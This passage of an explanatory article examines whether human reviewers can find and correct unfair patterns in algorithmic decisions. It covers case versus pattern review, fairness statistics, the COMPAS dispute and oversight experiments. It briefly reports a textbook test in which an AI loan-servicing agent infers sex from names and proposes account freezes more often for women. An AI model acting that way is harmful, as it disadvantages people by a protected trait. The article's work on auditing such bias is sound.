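# Human review of algorithmic decisions: can people find and correct a model's skewed pattern of outputs?

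## What human review is, and the argument that it can correct unfair patterns

Human review of algorithmic decisions is the practice of having people check what a statistical model decides or recommends about other people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview, a welfare payment or release before trial. Organisations use such models because they are fast and cheap per case, and they often keep a person in the process as a safeguard. A person may check a single output, or may study thousands of outputs together and then change the model. Much of the disagreement about whether review works comes from confusing these two activities.

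### One loan application

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. A model trained on the records of the bank's past borrowers uses her income, debts and employment record to estimate that she has a 14 percent chance of default. The bank's threshold is 12 percent, so the system recommends refusal. This is an algorithmic decision, which means a decision about a person made either by a model or by someone who has seen the model's score or recommendation.

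A loan officer now opens the file to do a case review, in which a person checks one output at a time and may reverse it. The officer asks about an eleven-month gap in the applicant's employment and learns that she was on maternity leave from a job she has since gone back to. The officer approves the loan. Departing from the model's output in a single case like this is called an override. It changes only this applicant's outcome, and the next woman with the same gap in her record will get the same score.

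Officers can err by trusting a model too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other information shows it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when following it would give better results.

A year later, an analyst at the bank pulls the records of 20,000 applications and compares selection rates, the share of each group that received the favourable decision. The bank approved 62 percent of men and 51 percent of women. Sex is a protected trait, a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. The gap could reflect differences in income or debt between the men and women who applied, so the analyst compares applicants with similar prospects of repaying. Suppose a gap remains because the model uses the employment record to mark down anyone with a break in work, even though women who took such breaks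 repaid as reliably as everyone else. Examining many decisions together in this way, usually with statistics, is called pattern review. The bank then drops that input and retrains the model. This is a system adjustment, a change to the model, its inputs, its target (the outcome it predicts) or its threshold that alters all later outputs. If Parliament instead passed a statute forbidding lenders to count parental leave, that would be systemic reform, which is change through official procedures, legislation, court rulings or constitutional amendment.

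The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) works through a similar hypothetical case, in which a lender uses an AI agent to service existing loans. A person reviews about three hundred of the agent's proposals a day, which leaves roughly a minute and a half for each in an eight-hour day. The agent has no field for sex but infers it from names. In a synthetic log of 6,000 accounts, it proposed adverse action, such as freezing the account, for 36.9 percent of the holders it classified as women and 31.2 percent of those it classified as men. To rule out a real difference in risk, the book compares the two groups within each of ten risk-score bands. The gap averages 6.0 percentage points.

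The fault had been planted to test whether the method could recover it, and the method did so almost exactly. The exercise shows that pattern review works on a good log, but not that lenders keep good logs, and the book stresses that nobody can audit an unrecorded action. It also says the remedy is to change the grounds on which the agent makes its proposals, rather than to rely on the person approving three hundred of them a day.

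### In, on and over the loop

Writers on human review usually describe the reviewer's position relative to a "loop", the running process that turns data into decisions. In the common version, given by Darapaneni and colleagues, a person *in the loop* approves each decision, a person *on the loop* monitors the stream and intervenes on exceptions, and a person *over the loop* sets objectives and reviews results in aggregate. The loan officer is in the loop and the analyst is over it. Each arrangement fails in its own way. Reviewers in the loop start to rubber-stamp decisions as volume rises, those on the loop become less vigilant, and those over the loop catch harm to individuals late.

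Sources define "in", "on" and "over the loop" differently. PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, guidance from Singapore's data protection regulator, uses "over" and "on" interchangeably for a supervisor who can take control when something unexpected happens. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in the law review article *Humans in the Loop*, define the person in the loop as anyone involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision, which includes some people whom others would place on the loop. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the terms by causation. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an output without them, and on the loop if it would produce one anyway but they can prevent, modify or override it. It follows, as *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) explains, that someone who routinely approves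 every output provides no oversight.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that the metaphor "human in the loop", like greenwashing, suggests safety while hiding what the person does and achieves. At least for unfair patterns, the person's position in the loop matters less than how many decisions they look at together. The terms "case review" and "pattern review" make that difference explicit.

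### The argument in seven premises

The argument that people can correct an unfair model, and that doing so is easier than correcting an unfair institution, depends on all of the following.

1. The organisation records the model's decisions and the data behind them.
2. People with access can query the model at will, including about applicants who do not exist.
3. An imbalance between groups therefore shows.
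4. People can tell which imbalances are wrong.
5. They can change the system so as to remove the wrong ones.
6. The change holds.
7. All this is faster than reforming people or laws.

The best-known defence is Mullainathan's (2019) newspaper column *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, which compares two studies he co-wrote, one about people and one about software.

For the first study, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered help-wanted advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés, each randomly assigned a white-sounding or African-American-sounding name. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks. *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives the rates as one callback for about every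 10 résumés with white-sounding names and one for about every 15 with African-American-sounding names. The gap was uniform across occupations, industries and employer sizes. The other study concerned a health-care algorithm that understated black patients' needs because it used past spending to measure sickness.

Mullainathan contrasts the work of finding bias in the résumé study with the work of finding it in the algorithm. For the résumé study, the researchers built a bank of invented applicants, collected job advertisements every day, faxed résumés, set up telephone numbers with voicemail and waited. Months passed before they had a single data point. Finding the algorithm's bias was a statistical exercise, equivalent to querying it about a given patient hundreds of thousands of times and mapping the racial differences in its outputs.

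The two cases also differ in how easily the bias can be corrected. The résumé study found bias on average but did not identify any one firm as responsible, and training people out of implicit bias appears to have a modest effect at best. The research team and the algorithm's manufacturer had each already built a prototype that would remove the algorithm's bias. When the team offered health systems free help in building a fairer version, many accepted. Mullainathan illustrates the difference with a family portrait from his childhood in which the faces barely showed, because the equipment's makers had calibrated it for white skin. He writes that such a camera is much easier to fix than a photographer who fails to see dark-skinned people.

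The column's argument is more conditional than its title. It depends on "proper regulation", which in his view the United States did not have. He wants organisations to store all the inputs to an algorithm, including the data used to build and test it, much as financial firms already keep extensive records without giving up commercial secrecy. He also wants a well-funded agency with highly trained auditors to examine this data. He concedes that better algorithms will not resolve the deep, structural bias in American society, which is no easier to fix than the bias in people.

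The two studies aren't fully comparable, because the résumé study probed many unconnected employers from outside, while the health-care study examined one product with access to its outputs. Without that access, researchers would have needed something closer to the résumé study's covert method. An employer that kept careful records of its own recruiters' choices could also find a fair amount of bias in them with ordinary statistics. So part of the advantage Mullainathan describes comes from access. Software still differs from people in that an investigator can give it the same hypothetical case twice with one detail changed, and a single edit to it changes every later output. The column reports a prototype and willing users, but no measurements from hospitals after the change, so it supports premise 5 much better than premise 6.

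### The legal version

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2019) applies the same idea to proving discrimination. American law forbids disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. In many settings it also forbids disparate impact, which is an unjustified adverse effect of a rule or practice on a protected group, whatever the intent. Either can be hard to prove against a human manager, because people lie about their reasons and research in psychology suggests that they often do not know them.

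The authors grant that nobody can tell what a machine-learning model will do by reading its code and that one has to run it, but they think a court doesn't need to read the code. They separate the trainer, a procedure that learns from past data, from the screener, the resulting rule that scores each applicant. People choose the outcome the trainer is to predict, the inputs it may consider, and the training procedure, including the sample of past cases. For example, a police force that ranks recruits by predicted arrests will favor different people from one that ranks them by predicted rapport with residents. The screener follows more or less mechanically from these choices, so any discrimination in it must have entered through one of them.

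That gives an investigator definite things to do:

- Train the model again on a different outcome and see whether the gap between groups shrinks.
- Train it again from the firm's own data and see whether the result predicts much better than the firm's version, which would suggest tampering or neglect.
- Take one rejected candidate, change one characteristic, and see whether the answer changes.

An investigator can't do any of this with a hiring manager. The method also lets the investigator calculate how much predicted performance, if any, a firm would give up for each reduction in disparate impact.

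On this account, telling which imbalances are wrong (premise 4) is harder than it looks. A gap between groups does not by itself prove discrimination, because an accurate model will reproduce real differences in the groups' circumstances. Withholding the protected trait from a model does not rule out discrimination either, because the model may rely on a correlated input, and withholding the trait can even make things worse. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a firm whose managers rate men's sales work sensibly but give women the lowest ratings regardless of their work. A model without data on sex has to treat all ratings the same way, so it marks women down, while a model with that data learns to ignore the ratings for women.

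Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, try to make the idea measurable by counting only "unjustified" disparities, such as an advantage for members of one group over similarly qualified members of another. This is a clear improvement on comparing raw selection rates, but someone still has to decide what counts as a qualification for the job or the loan, and data can't settle that judgement. In *AI Bias Is Correctable. Human Bias?*, published by the technology-policy think tank ITIF, David Moschella argues that AI systems need only beat the available alternatives, but even he grants that people often disagree about which biases are bad.

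The legal argument also depends on access to the algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now unless the law requires firms to store an algorithm's components and open them to examination. Public agencies often buy their models from vendors who want to keep the workings secret and can charge high prices for updates. An agency that cannot afford the updates keeps using predictions based on old data, even though conditions have changed. This is a problem for premises 5 and 6 because, although software may be easy to change, the people who find a fault often cannot edit it. In *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020) argue that algorithms can increase the risk of discrimination as organisations apply them today, but could make it easier to detect with the right legal changes.

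The 2019 paper says very little about the person who checks individual outputs, mostly in footnotes. It observes that a well-regulated system will show exactly where people overrode an algorithm. But each override also brings back human ambiguity, so on this view the loan officer needs to be audited too.

### Objections of principle

Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticise two common arguments. The "Awful Human Argument" holds that people decide so badly that machines must do better. The "Better Together Argument" holds that people with machines decide better than people alone. They reply that people and machines decide in different ways, which makes them hard to combine. Models work on what somebody has quantified, so they give measurable factors more weight in a decision. A sentencing model may predict reoffending, but it cannot determine how much reoffending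 should count. Drawing on the policy scholar Ben Green, they add that algorithms offer consistency and rule-following while people offer flexibility and discretion, and that policymakers who ask for both rarely explain which should take priority when they conflict. Reviewers are also under pressure to agree with the model, because agreement needs no defence, whereas an override is likely to attract suspicion and require a written justification.

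Most of these objections apply to the loan officer but not to the analyst. One of their points applies to both. A biased model applies its bias consistently and in bulk, while human inconsistency dilutes the harm. That seems right as an explanation of why a faulty model can do more damage than a faulty official. But consistency also lets an analyst find the fault in the records and correct many decisions with one repair. The point shows that more harm is done when pattern review comes late, but it doesn't show that pattern review fails. Their remarks on accuracy are harder to answer, and premise 4 has to hold up against them. In an unequal society an accurate prediction may itself be biased, and for a question like the proper length of a prison sentence there may be no correct answer to check the model against.

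Crootof and colleagues argue that putting a person beside a machine creates a new system with faults of its own, which can just as easily combine human slowness and prejudice with mechanical rigidity. Most rules that require this pairing assume that it will combine the machine's consistency with the person's understanding of context. Crootof and colleagues call this assumption the "MABA-MABA trap", after engineering lists of what "Men Are Better At" and what "Machines Are Better At", the first of which was written in 1951 for air traffic control. They cite sixteen crashes in which Tesla's driving software handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact. A person may well be better than software at dealing with strange debris on the road, but not in under a second. The loan officer with ninety seconds per file has a milder version of the same problem.

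They also complain that lawmakers seldom say what the person is supposed to do, and they distinguish nine roles. For the loan officer, these roles are roughly as follows.

| Role | What the officer is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix factual errors, adapt the output to unusual circumstances, or counteract bias |
| Resilience | Take over, or halt lending, when the system breaks down |
| Justificatory | Give the applicant reasons |
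| Dignitary | Show the applicant the respect of a human decision-maker |
| Accountability | Carry the liability or the blame |
| Stand-in | Serve as proof that the bank has done something, or represent human values |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence |
| Interface | Help people to use the system |

Correcting bias makes up only a third of one row in the table. A bank officer employed to give reasons or absorb blame can do that job well without changing the pattern of approvals. Human review has a mixed record even at correcting plain errors. A later audit found that Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment-benefit fraud was wrong in 93 percent of cases. Among the accusations that a person had reviewed, 44 percent were still wrong.

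### Which review the argument is about

Every premise of the argument, from recording to adjustment, describes the work of an analyst. Mullainathan's trained auditors and the investigators whom Kleinberg and his co-authors imagine do not approve applications one by one. The usual safeguard, however, is review of individual cases. Crootof and colleagues adopted a narrow definition, a person involved in one particular decision, because lawmakers tend to think that way, but they consider it the wrong way to frame regulation. The loan officer sees a single file and has no selection rates to compare. PDPC notes more generally that some risks to individuals may appear only at the group level.

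So a finding that reviewers rubber-stamp their cases does not refute Mullainathan's argument, and a successful audit is not evidence that the loan officer's reviews helped.

Different kinds of evidence therefore bear on different premises. Inquiries into deployed systems show whether organisations keep usable records and let anyone query the model (premises 1 and 2), and the law determines whether they have to. Whether an imbalance is noticeable (premise 3) depends on the observer. Statistical theory gives the number of cases needed to distinguish a gap of a given size from chance, while laboratory experiments and field studies of judges, caseworkers and recruiters show what people notice when they see cases one at a time. Premise 4 is partly a moral and legal question, although experiments can test whether reviewers recognise a skew that the experimenters introduced deliberately.

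Premises 5 and 6 are best tested by measuring the same system before and after someone changed it, preferably some years after. Testing premise 7 requires dates, because a fair comparison with legislation has to count the time from when the faulty model went into use. An adjustment that took a week may have followed years in which nobody looked for the fault.

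## Statistical theory: what one case can show and what only many cases can

### Two hundred borderline applicants

Suppose a lender's model scores 200 applicants, all close to the approval threshold. 100 belong to group A and 100 to group B, and the two groups' files are about equally good. A sensible loan officer could approve or refuse any one of them. The model approves 60 applicants from group A and 40 from group B.

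A reviewer goes through the 200 files one at a time. Each refusal has a sound reason, such as a late card payment or a short spell in the current job, and the approvals are sound too. To override a decision, the reviewer needs a reason to think it is wrong, and none of the files gives one. The reviewer therefore signs off all 200 decisions without making a mistake in any individual case.

Comparing all 200 outcomes reveals a problem. If the model treated the groups alike, a gap this wide would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. A neutral model that also granted 100 loans would have given about 50 to each group, so about ten people in group B probably missed out, though nobody can say which ten. No single refusal called for an explanation, but the gap does, and it may turn out to have a good one.

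In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish case review from pattern review in much the same way, calling them real-time and systemic oversight. They also say that anyone monitoring a system must receive the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. The reviewer of the borderline files doesn't receive it, because the evidence is in the other 199 files, so more training or more time per file would not help.

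### How many cases it takes to see a gap

A reviewer who handles a steady stream of cases might still hope to notice a gap eventually. How long that takes depends on the size of the gap. Say the model approves 30 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other. The reviewer wants an 80 percent chance of finding the gap if it exists, and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample-size calculations, gives the usual approximate formula for comparing two proportions. With these figures it becomes

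n = [1.960 × √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75) + 0.842 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8)]² ÷ (0.3 − 0.2)²

where n is the number of cases needed in each group, 0.25 is the average of the two selection rates, and 1.960 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution that go with the 5 percent and 80 percent targets. The answer is about 290 per group.

A reviewer who sees 20 cases a day, half from each group, needs about 29 working days to see enough cases. They must also keep a running count, because memory is not reliable enough. On an average day they see three approvals in one group and two in the other, and on roughly two days in five the less favoured group has at least as many approvals as the other. A reviewer who sees only refusals cannot calculate a selection rate, however many cases they count.

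Detecting a smaller gap takes far more cases, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the difference. Distinguishing 25 percent from 20 percent takes about 1,090 cases per group, or 109 days at the same pace. An analyst with the records of 20,000 applications can find either gap in an afternoon. Premise 3 of the argument, that an imbalance is visible, therefore holds for the analyst but mostly fails for the case reviewer.

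Even a reviewer who keeps a tally can raise too many false alarms. The 5 percent false-alarm rate applies to one look at a sample whose size was fixed beforehand. A reviewer who checks the running total every evening, and raises the alarm the first time it looks significant, will exceed that rate. Sequential tests avoid this problem, and *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) recommends them because an auditor can watch decisions as they arrive and stop whenever there is enough evidence. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) applies the idea to an auditor who queries a deployed model and sees little more than its answers. The auditor keeps querying until there is enough evidence to tell whether the gap is within a set tolerance. This is the kind of probing promised in premise 2, though the result applies only to the pool of inputs the auditor drew from.

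Even complete records can contain too few cases to show that a model disadvantages a small group. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculate the minimum group size in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. If a model refuses 90 percent of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, before the result counts as significant evidence of disadvantage. Twenty refusals out of twenty would not be enough, because at that overall rate chance alone produces such a run about one time in eight. Groups shrink quickly when an analyst combines traits, for example by looking at women over fifty from one ethnic minority.

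Many organisations skip the test and use a fixed cut-off. The best known is the American "four-fifths rule", which flags a selection rate below 80 percent of the most favoured group's. Such a cut-off treats a group of ten the same as a group of 10,000. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* calculated that the rule would miss a large number of real cases of discrimination and condemn fair practices a substantial fraction of the time.

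### Review as signal detection

Case review also has a more modest purpose, catching individual mistakes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing it with signal detection theory, a framework for judgements based on noisy evidence, such as whether a faint tone sounded. Here the signal is a wrong output, so reversing one is a hit and letting it stand is a miss. Reversing a correct output is a false alarm.

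Signal detection theory distinguishes a reviewer's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from their response bias, which is how readily they report an error given the same evidence. A plain count of errors combines the two. If two reviewers are equally sensitive, the more suspicious one will have more hits (wrong outputs flagged) and more false alarms (right outputs flagged).

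A reviewer's results also depend on the base rate, which here is the share of the model's decisions that are wrong. Suppose 50 decisions in 1,000 are wrong, and a reviewer reverses 60 percent of the wrong ones and 10 percent of the right ones.

| Model's decision | Reviewer reverses it | Reviewer leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (50) | 30 hits | 20 misses |
| Right (950) | 95 false alarms | 855 correct |

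The reviewer raised the number of errors from 50 to 115, despite catching most of the model's mistakes and leaving nine out of ten good decisions alone. Of the 115 errors, 20 are model mistakes the reviewer missed and 95 are good decisions the reviewer wrongly changed. About three in four of the reviewer's 125 overrides were wrong.

The break-even point follows from setting repairs equal to new damage. Let b be the share of decisions that are wrong, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. Review repairs a share h × b of all decisions and spoils a share f × (1 − b). It reduces errors only if

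f < h × b ÷ (1 − b)

With h = 0.6 and b = 0.05, the limit on the false-alarm rate is about 3.2 percent. Even a reviewer who caught every error would have to stay below 5.3 percent. If the model were worse and got 200 decisions in 1,000 wrong, the limit would rise to 15 percent, and the same reviewer, with a 10 percent false-alarm rate, would become useful by reducing the total errors from 200 to 160. Improving a model therefore makes its reviewer's job harder, because the reviewer must raise fewer false alarms to be useful. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* gives the example of a hospital where the diagnostic system is right in 90 percent of cases and the doctors in 80 percent, and raises the question of how often the doctors will be able to pick out the system's mistakes.

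The reviewer could avoid doing harm by intervening less. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives the formula for the best threshold, which depends on how common the signal is, on sensitivity, and on how good or bad each outcome is. If we assume the theory's usual bell curves and treat both kinds of error as equally bad, a reviewer using the best threshold would reverse about 12 percent of the wrong decisions and fewer than half a percent of the right ones. That would leave about 47 errors in the thousand files instead of 50. To correct many more, the reviewer would need better evidence about which decisions are wrong.

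Repairing one of the model's errors may not matter as much or as little as spoiling a good decision. If a bank gave a repair three times the weight, the break-even rate would rise to about 9.5 percent, but our reviewer would still fall slightly short of breaking even.

Error totals can also hide differences between reviewers. A reviewer with a 60 percent hit rate and a 3.2 percent false-alarm rate leaves about 50 errors, and so does one who never opens a file, but the errors fall on different people and only the first reviewer has changed anything. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) raises a similar problem with research on AI advice, which tends to measure accuracy and agreement with the machine. Neither measure shows whether a system's design has changed how much evidence people require before they act.

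All these rates are invented to illustrate the arithmetic, but experiments have measured how well reviewers do in practice. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* suggests that physicians may have difficulty detecting a malfunctioning system, and that hospitals and developers may be better able to detect bias across many cases.

Unfairness fits the framework less well than inaccuracy does. *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026) defines sensitivity here as the ability to tell cases with evidence of discrimination from cases without it. In the borderline example, anyone who reads one file at a time has zero sensitivity, because the ten people in group B who lost out have files just like those of people a neutral model would also have refused. Reversing more refusals would therefore produce hits and false alarms at the same rate.

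### Fewer errors, same ratio

A much better reviewer might never overturn a correct decision and might correct half of the model's wrongful refusals in both groups. If each group has 1,000 creditworthy applicants, and the model wrongly refuses 10 percent of them in one group and 5 percent in the other, this reviewer reduces wrongful refusals from 100 to 50 in the first group and from 50 to 25 in the second.

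Seventy-five people get loans they would otherwise have missed, and the gap narrows from 5 percentage points to 2.5. But a creditworthy member of the first group is still twice as likely to be wrongly refused as one in the second. When reviewers catch the same share of errors in each group, both error rates fall by the same proportion, so their ratio stays the same.

To bring both groups to 2.5 percent, the reviewer would have to catch 75 percent of the wrongful refusals in the first group and 50 percent in the second. Searching the first group's files harder would require somebody to have found the pattern already, and it would mean treating files differently because of a protected trait. If the reviewer instead happened to catch 40 percent in the first group and 60 percent in the second, the rates would fall to 6 percent and 2 percent, but the ratio between them would rise to three to one.

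### Three ways to measure the same gap

Pattern review avoids these limits, but patterns are also hard to interpret. A raw gap in selection rates, the obvious measure, can result from real differences between the groups without any unfairness. Equal rates can also mislead. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that a model may favour a group's members on one feature and mark them down on another, so that the two biases cancel in the total.

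The traditional remedy is to control for every recorded factor and check whether people who match on all of them still fare differently by race or sex. Jung and colleagues use the US Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) to explain why this is the wrong method for disparate impact. The company required a high-school diploma for promotion, which shut out many Black employees and had little to do with job performance. An analyst who compared only employees with the same schooling would have found a smaller racial gap, because that comparison leaves out the effect of the diploma rule itself. The legal scholar Ian Ayres calls this included-variable bias.

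Jung and colleagues therefore control only for risk, which they define as the expected benefit of taking the action, estimated from what is known about the person beforehand. Examples are the expected profit on a loan and the chance that someone the police have stopped is carrying a weapon. A factor such as a diploma then counts only so far as it predicts the outcome that matters.

They try the method on human decisions, those of New York City police officers. Officers may frisk a pedestrian they have stopped, patting down the outer clothing, if they believe the person has a weapon. Between 2008 and 2011, officers made 2.2 million stops and recorded each on a standard form, with the time and place, the suspected crime, the person's age, sex and race, and reasons such as "furtive movements" or a "suspicious bulge". They frisked 44 percent of the white people they stopped, 57 percent of the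 Black people and 58 percent of the Hispanic people. Only 1.7 percent of frisks turned up a weapon.

The analysis has three steps.

1. The researchers train a model on about a million stops from 2008 and 2009, using only those in which an officer frisked the person, to predict from the form whether a frisk would find a weapon. They then use it to estimate the risk for each of the 1.2 million stops in 2010 and 2011.
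2. They run a regression of the frisk decision on estimated risk and race alone. The coefficients on race give the gap between people who were equally likely to be armed.
3. They calculate how far that gap could move if the risk estimates are wrong.

| What the analyst holds equal | Extra frisk rate for Black and Hispanic pedestrians | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13–14 points | Groups may differ in relevant ways |
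| Everything recorded before the frisk | 3–4 points | Takes unjustified criteria for granted |
| Estimated risk of carrying a weapon | about 15 points | Depends on the risk estimates |

The same records can yield a gap of 3 points or of 15, depending on what the analysis adjusts for. Controlling for everything officers recorded shrinks the gap because they noted things like furtive movements, which correlate with race but predict weapons poorly. Adjusting for the risk that a person was armed makes the gap slightly wider than the raw one, because the white people officers stopped were on average more likely to be armed but less likely to be frisked.

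The weakness is that some outcomes are never observed. The records show whether someone carried a weapon only if an officer frisked them, so the model has to estimate the outcome for everyone else from people who may differ from them. Lenders have the same problem because they never learn whether an applicant they refused would have repaid. Officers may also have noticed things that the form doesn't record.

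To test how much missing information could affect the estimates, the researchers deleted 20 items from the data, the boxes describing the circumstances that prompted the stop, and estimated everyone's risk again. The estimates moved by 0.7 percentage points on average, a large change relative to the base rate of 1.7 percent. If the original estimates were off by that much, the gap would still be more than 7.5 points for both groups. This is good evidence that imperfect estimates did not create the disparity, but it cannot be conclusive, because the test assumes that whatever the form leaves out matters no more than those 20 boxes did.

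The police data suit the method unusually well, because a frisk has one clear purpose and either finds a weapon or doesn't. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that in college admissions, for example, it isn't clear how to define the outcome. Some analysts also lack data on race. Even in New York, the method does not settle every comparison. Officers frisked Hispanic pedestrians more often than Black pedestrians among people at low risk, but less often among people at high risk, so which group fared worse depends on how the analyst averages over risk levels.

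### Why the measures of fairness conflict

Even an analyst with perfect data, including every outcome, has to decide which rates ought to be equal. The best-known dispute over a risk model was about this choice. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their likelihood of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica correctly reported that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk label meant the same for both races, since about the same share of the people who received it reoffended.

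Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that they had to conflict. Four quantities describe how a yes-or-no label performs in one group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of those labelled high risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low risk.
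- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labels high risk.

Take a group of N people. N × p of them reoffend, and the tool correctly labels N × p × (1 − FNR) as high risk. These correct labels are a share PPV of all high-risk labels, so for each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect ones. Multiplying gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the N × (1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives the false-positive rate:

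FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose the tool is equally good in two groups by Northpointe's standard, with a PPV of 0.6 in each, and misses 30 percent of reoffenders in both. If half of the first group reoffends, its false-positive rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.7, or 47 percent. If 30 percent of the second group reoffends, its rate is 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.7, or 20 percent. A person who will not reoffend is therefore more than twice as likely to be labeled high-risk in the first group. This difference comes entirely from the groups' base rates of reoffending. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants.

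An engineer can shift the imbalance from one error rate to another but cannot remove it. To bring the first group's false-positive rate down to 20 percent while keeping the PPV at 0.6, the tool would have to miss 70 percent of that group's reoffenders, compared with 30 percent of the other group's.

The conflict is reversed when an analyst splits the same data by sex. According to figures in *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), COMPAS had a false-positive rate of about 32 percent for both men and women, so its results were equal on ProPublica's measure. But 63.5 percent of the men it labelled high risk reoffended, compared with about 51 percent of the women. A judge who gives the label the same weight for both sexes will therefore be too hard on the women.

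Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a broader result for scores that express a probability. Three conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The first is calibration, which requires, for example, that 30 percent of the people in each group who receive a score of 30 percent reoffend. The second is that reoffenders receive the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same requirement for non-reoffenders.

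Let p be a group's base rate of reoffending, x the average score among its reoffenders, and y the average score among everyone else in the group. If the scores are calibrated, the group's average score equals its base rate, so p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). If x and y are the same in two groups, p must be the same too. The only exception is x = 1 and y = 0, where the scores are never wrong. Even meeting these conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

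The theorem applies equally to human judgement, so it gives no reason to prefer a parole board to a model. It does limit what adjusting a model can achieve. Mullainathan, who wrote the column on fixing biased algorithms, helped to prove that in most real settings a critic can find some natural standard of fairness that a given system violates. Fixing a model by one standard therefore often makes it worse by another.

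Statistics can be used to calculate the drawbacks of each standard, but not to choose between them. A defendant who would not have reoffended has good reason to want equal false-positive rates, while a judge who has to act on the label has good reason to want it to mean the same for everyone. Someone might also object to the base rates themselves, since they count arrests, which depend partly on where the police look. Deciding whose complaint should prevail is a value judgement. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, who proved the trade-off theorem, expressly decline to recommend a measure.

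This leaves a gap in premise 4 that more data cannot fill. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, ask whether a monitoring tool has succeeded if it detects only one kind of unfairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes a hypothetical company that sells software for choosing whom to interview and tests its fairness against the company's own minimum selection rates for minority groups. It is unclear whether the seller's standard would bind a reviewer at the firm that buys the software. Nobody can count that reviewer's hits and misses until someone with the authority to choose a standard has done so.

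## Laboratory experiments: do reviewers notice and correct a skewed model?

In these experiments, researchers choose the standard of fairness or accuracy and build the fault into the model themselves, so they can count how often reviewers correct it. They have tested online workers, personnel managers, bankers and doctors. Reviewers did not reliably remove the fault in any of the experiments described here. They followed the model closely in some and largely ignored it in others, so excessive trust in machines can't be the whole explanation.

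### Findings up to 2024

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to estimate how likely criminal defendants were to miss court or be arrested again before trial. Some workers saw a risk model's prediction first. These workers still predicted less accurately than the model alone, and they could not judge how accurate either they or the model had been. Seeing the model's score also led them towards higher estimates for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants, so review can add a skew that is absent from the model's own scores.

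Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, gave 292 people a prediction task with a recommendation from either an algorithm or another participant. Some could adjust the recommendation and others had to accept it. People were more willing to use the algorithm when they could adjust its recommendations, but they were less likely to intervene when those recommendations were worst. This may be partly because someone who finds the task hard has little to check a bad answer against.

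Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 measurements from 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, a person and a machine together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses were in decision tasks, such as classifying an image or forecasting demand, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Combinations also gained where people alone were better than the machine, and lost where the machine was better. Ben Wilson and colleagues, in their critique of the loop metaphor, infer that a better model may lead to worse results once a person reviews it. Signal-detection calculations support the same inference.

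That meta-analysis used a demanding benchmark, and many combinations of person and machine that fell short of the machine alone still beat an unaided person. It also measured performance rather than fairness between groups. The two largest of the newer experiments studied fairness directly.

### Reviewers who knew that the model discriminated

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran the largest of the newer experiments. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe its three stages in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

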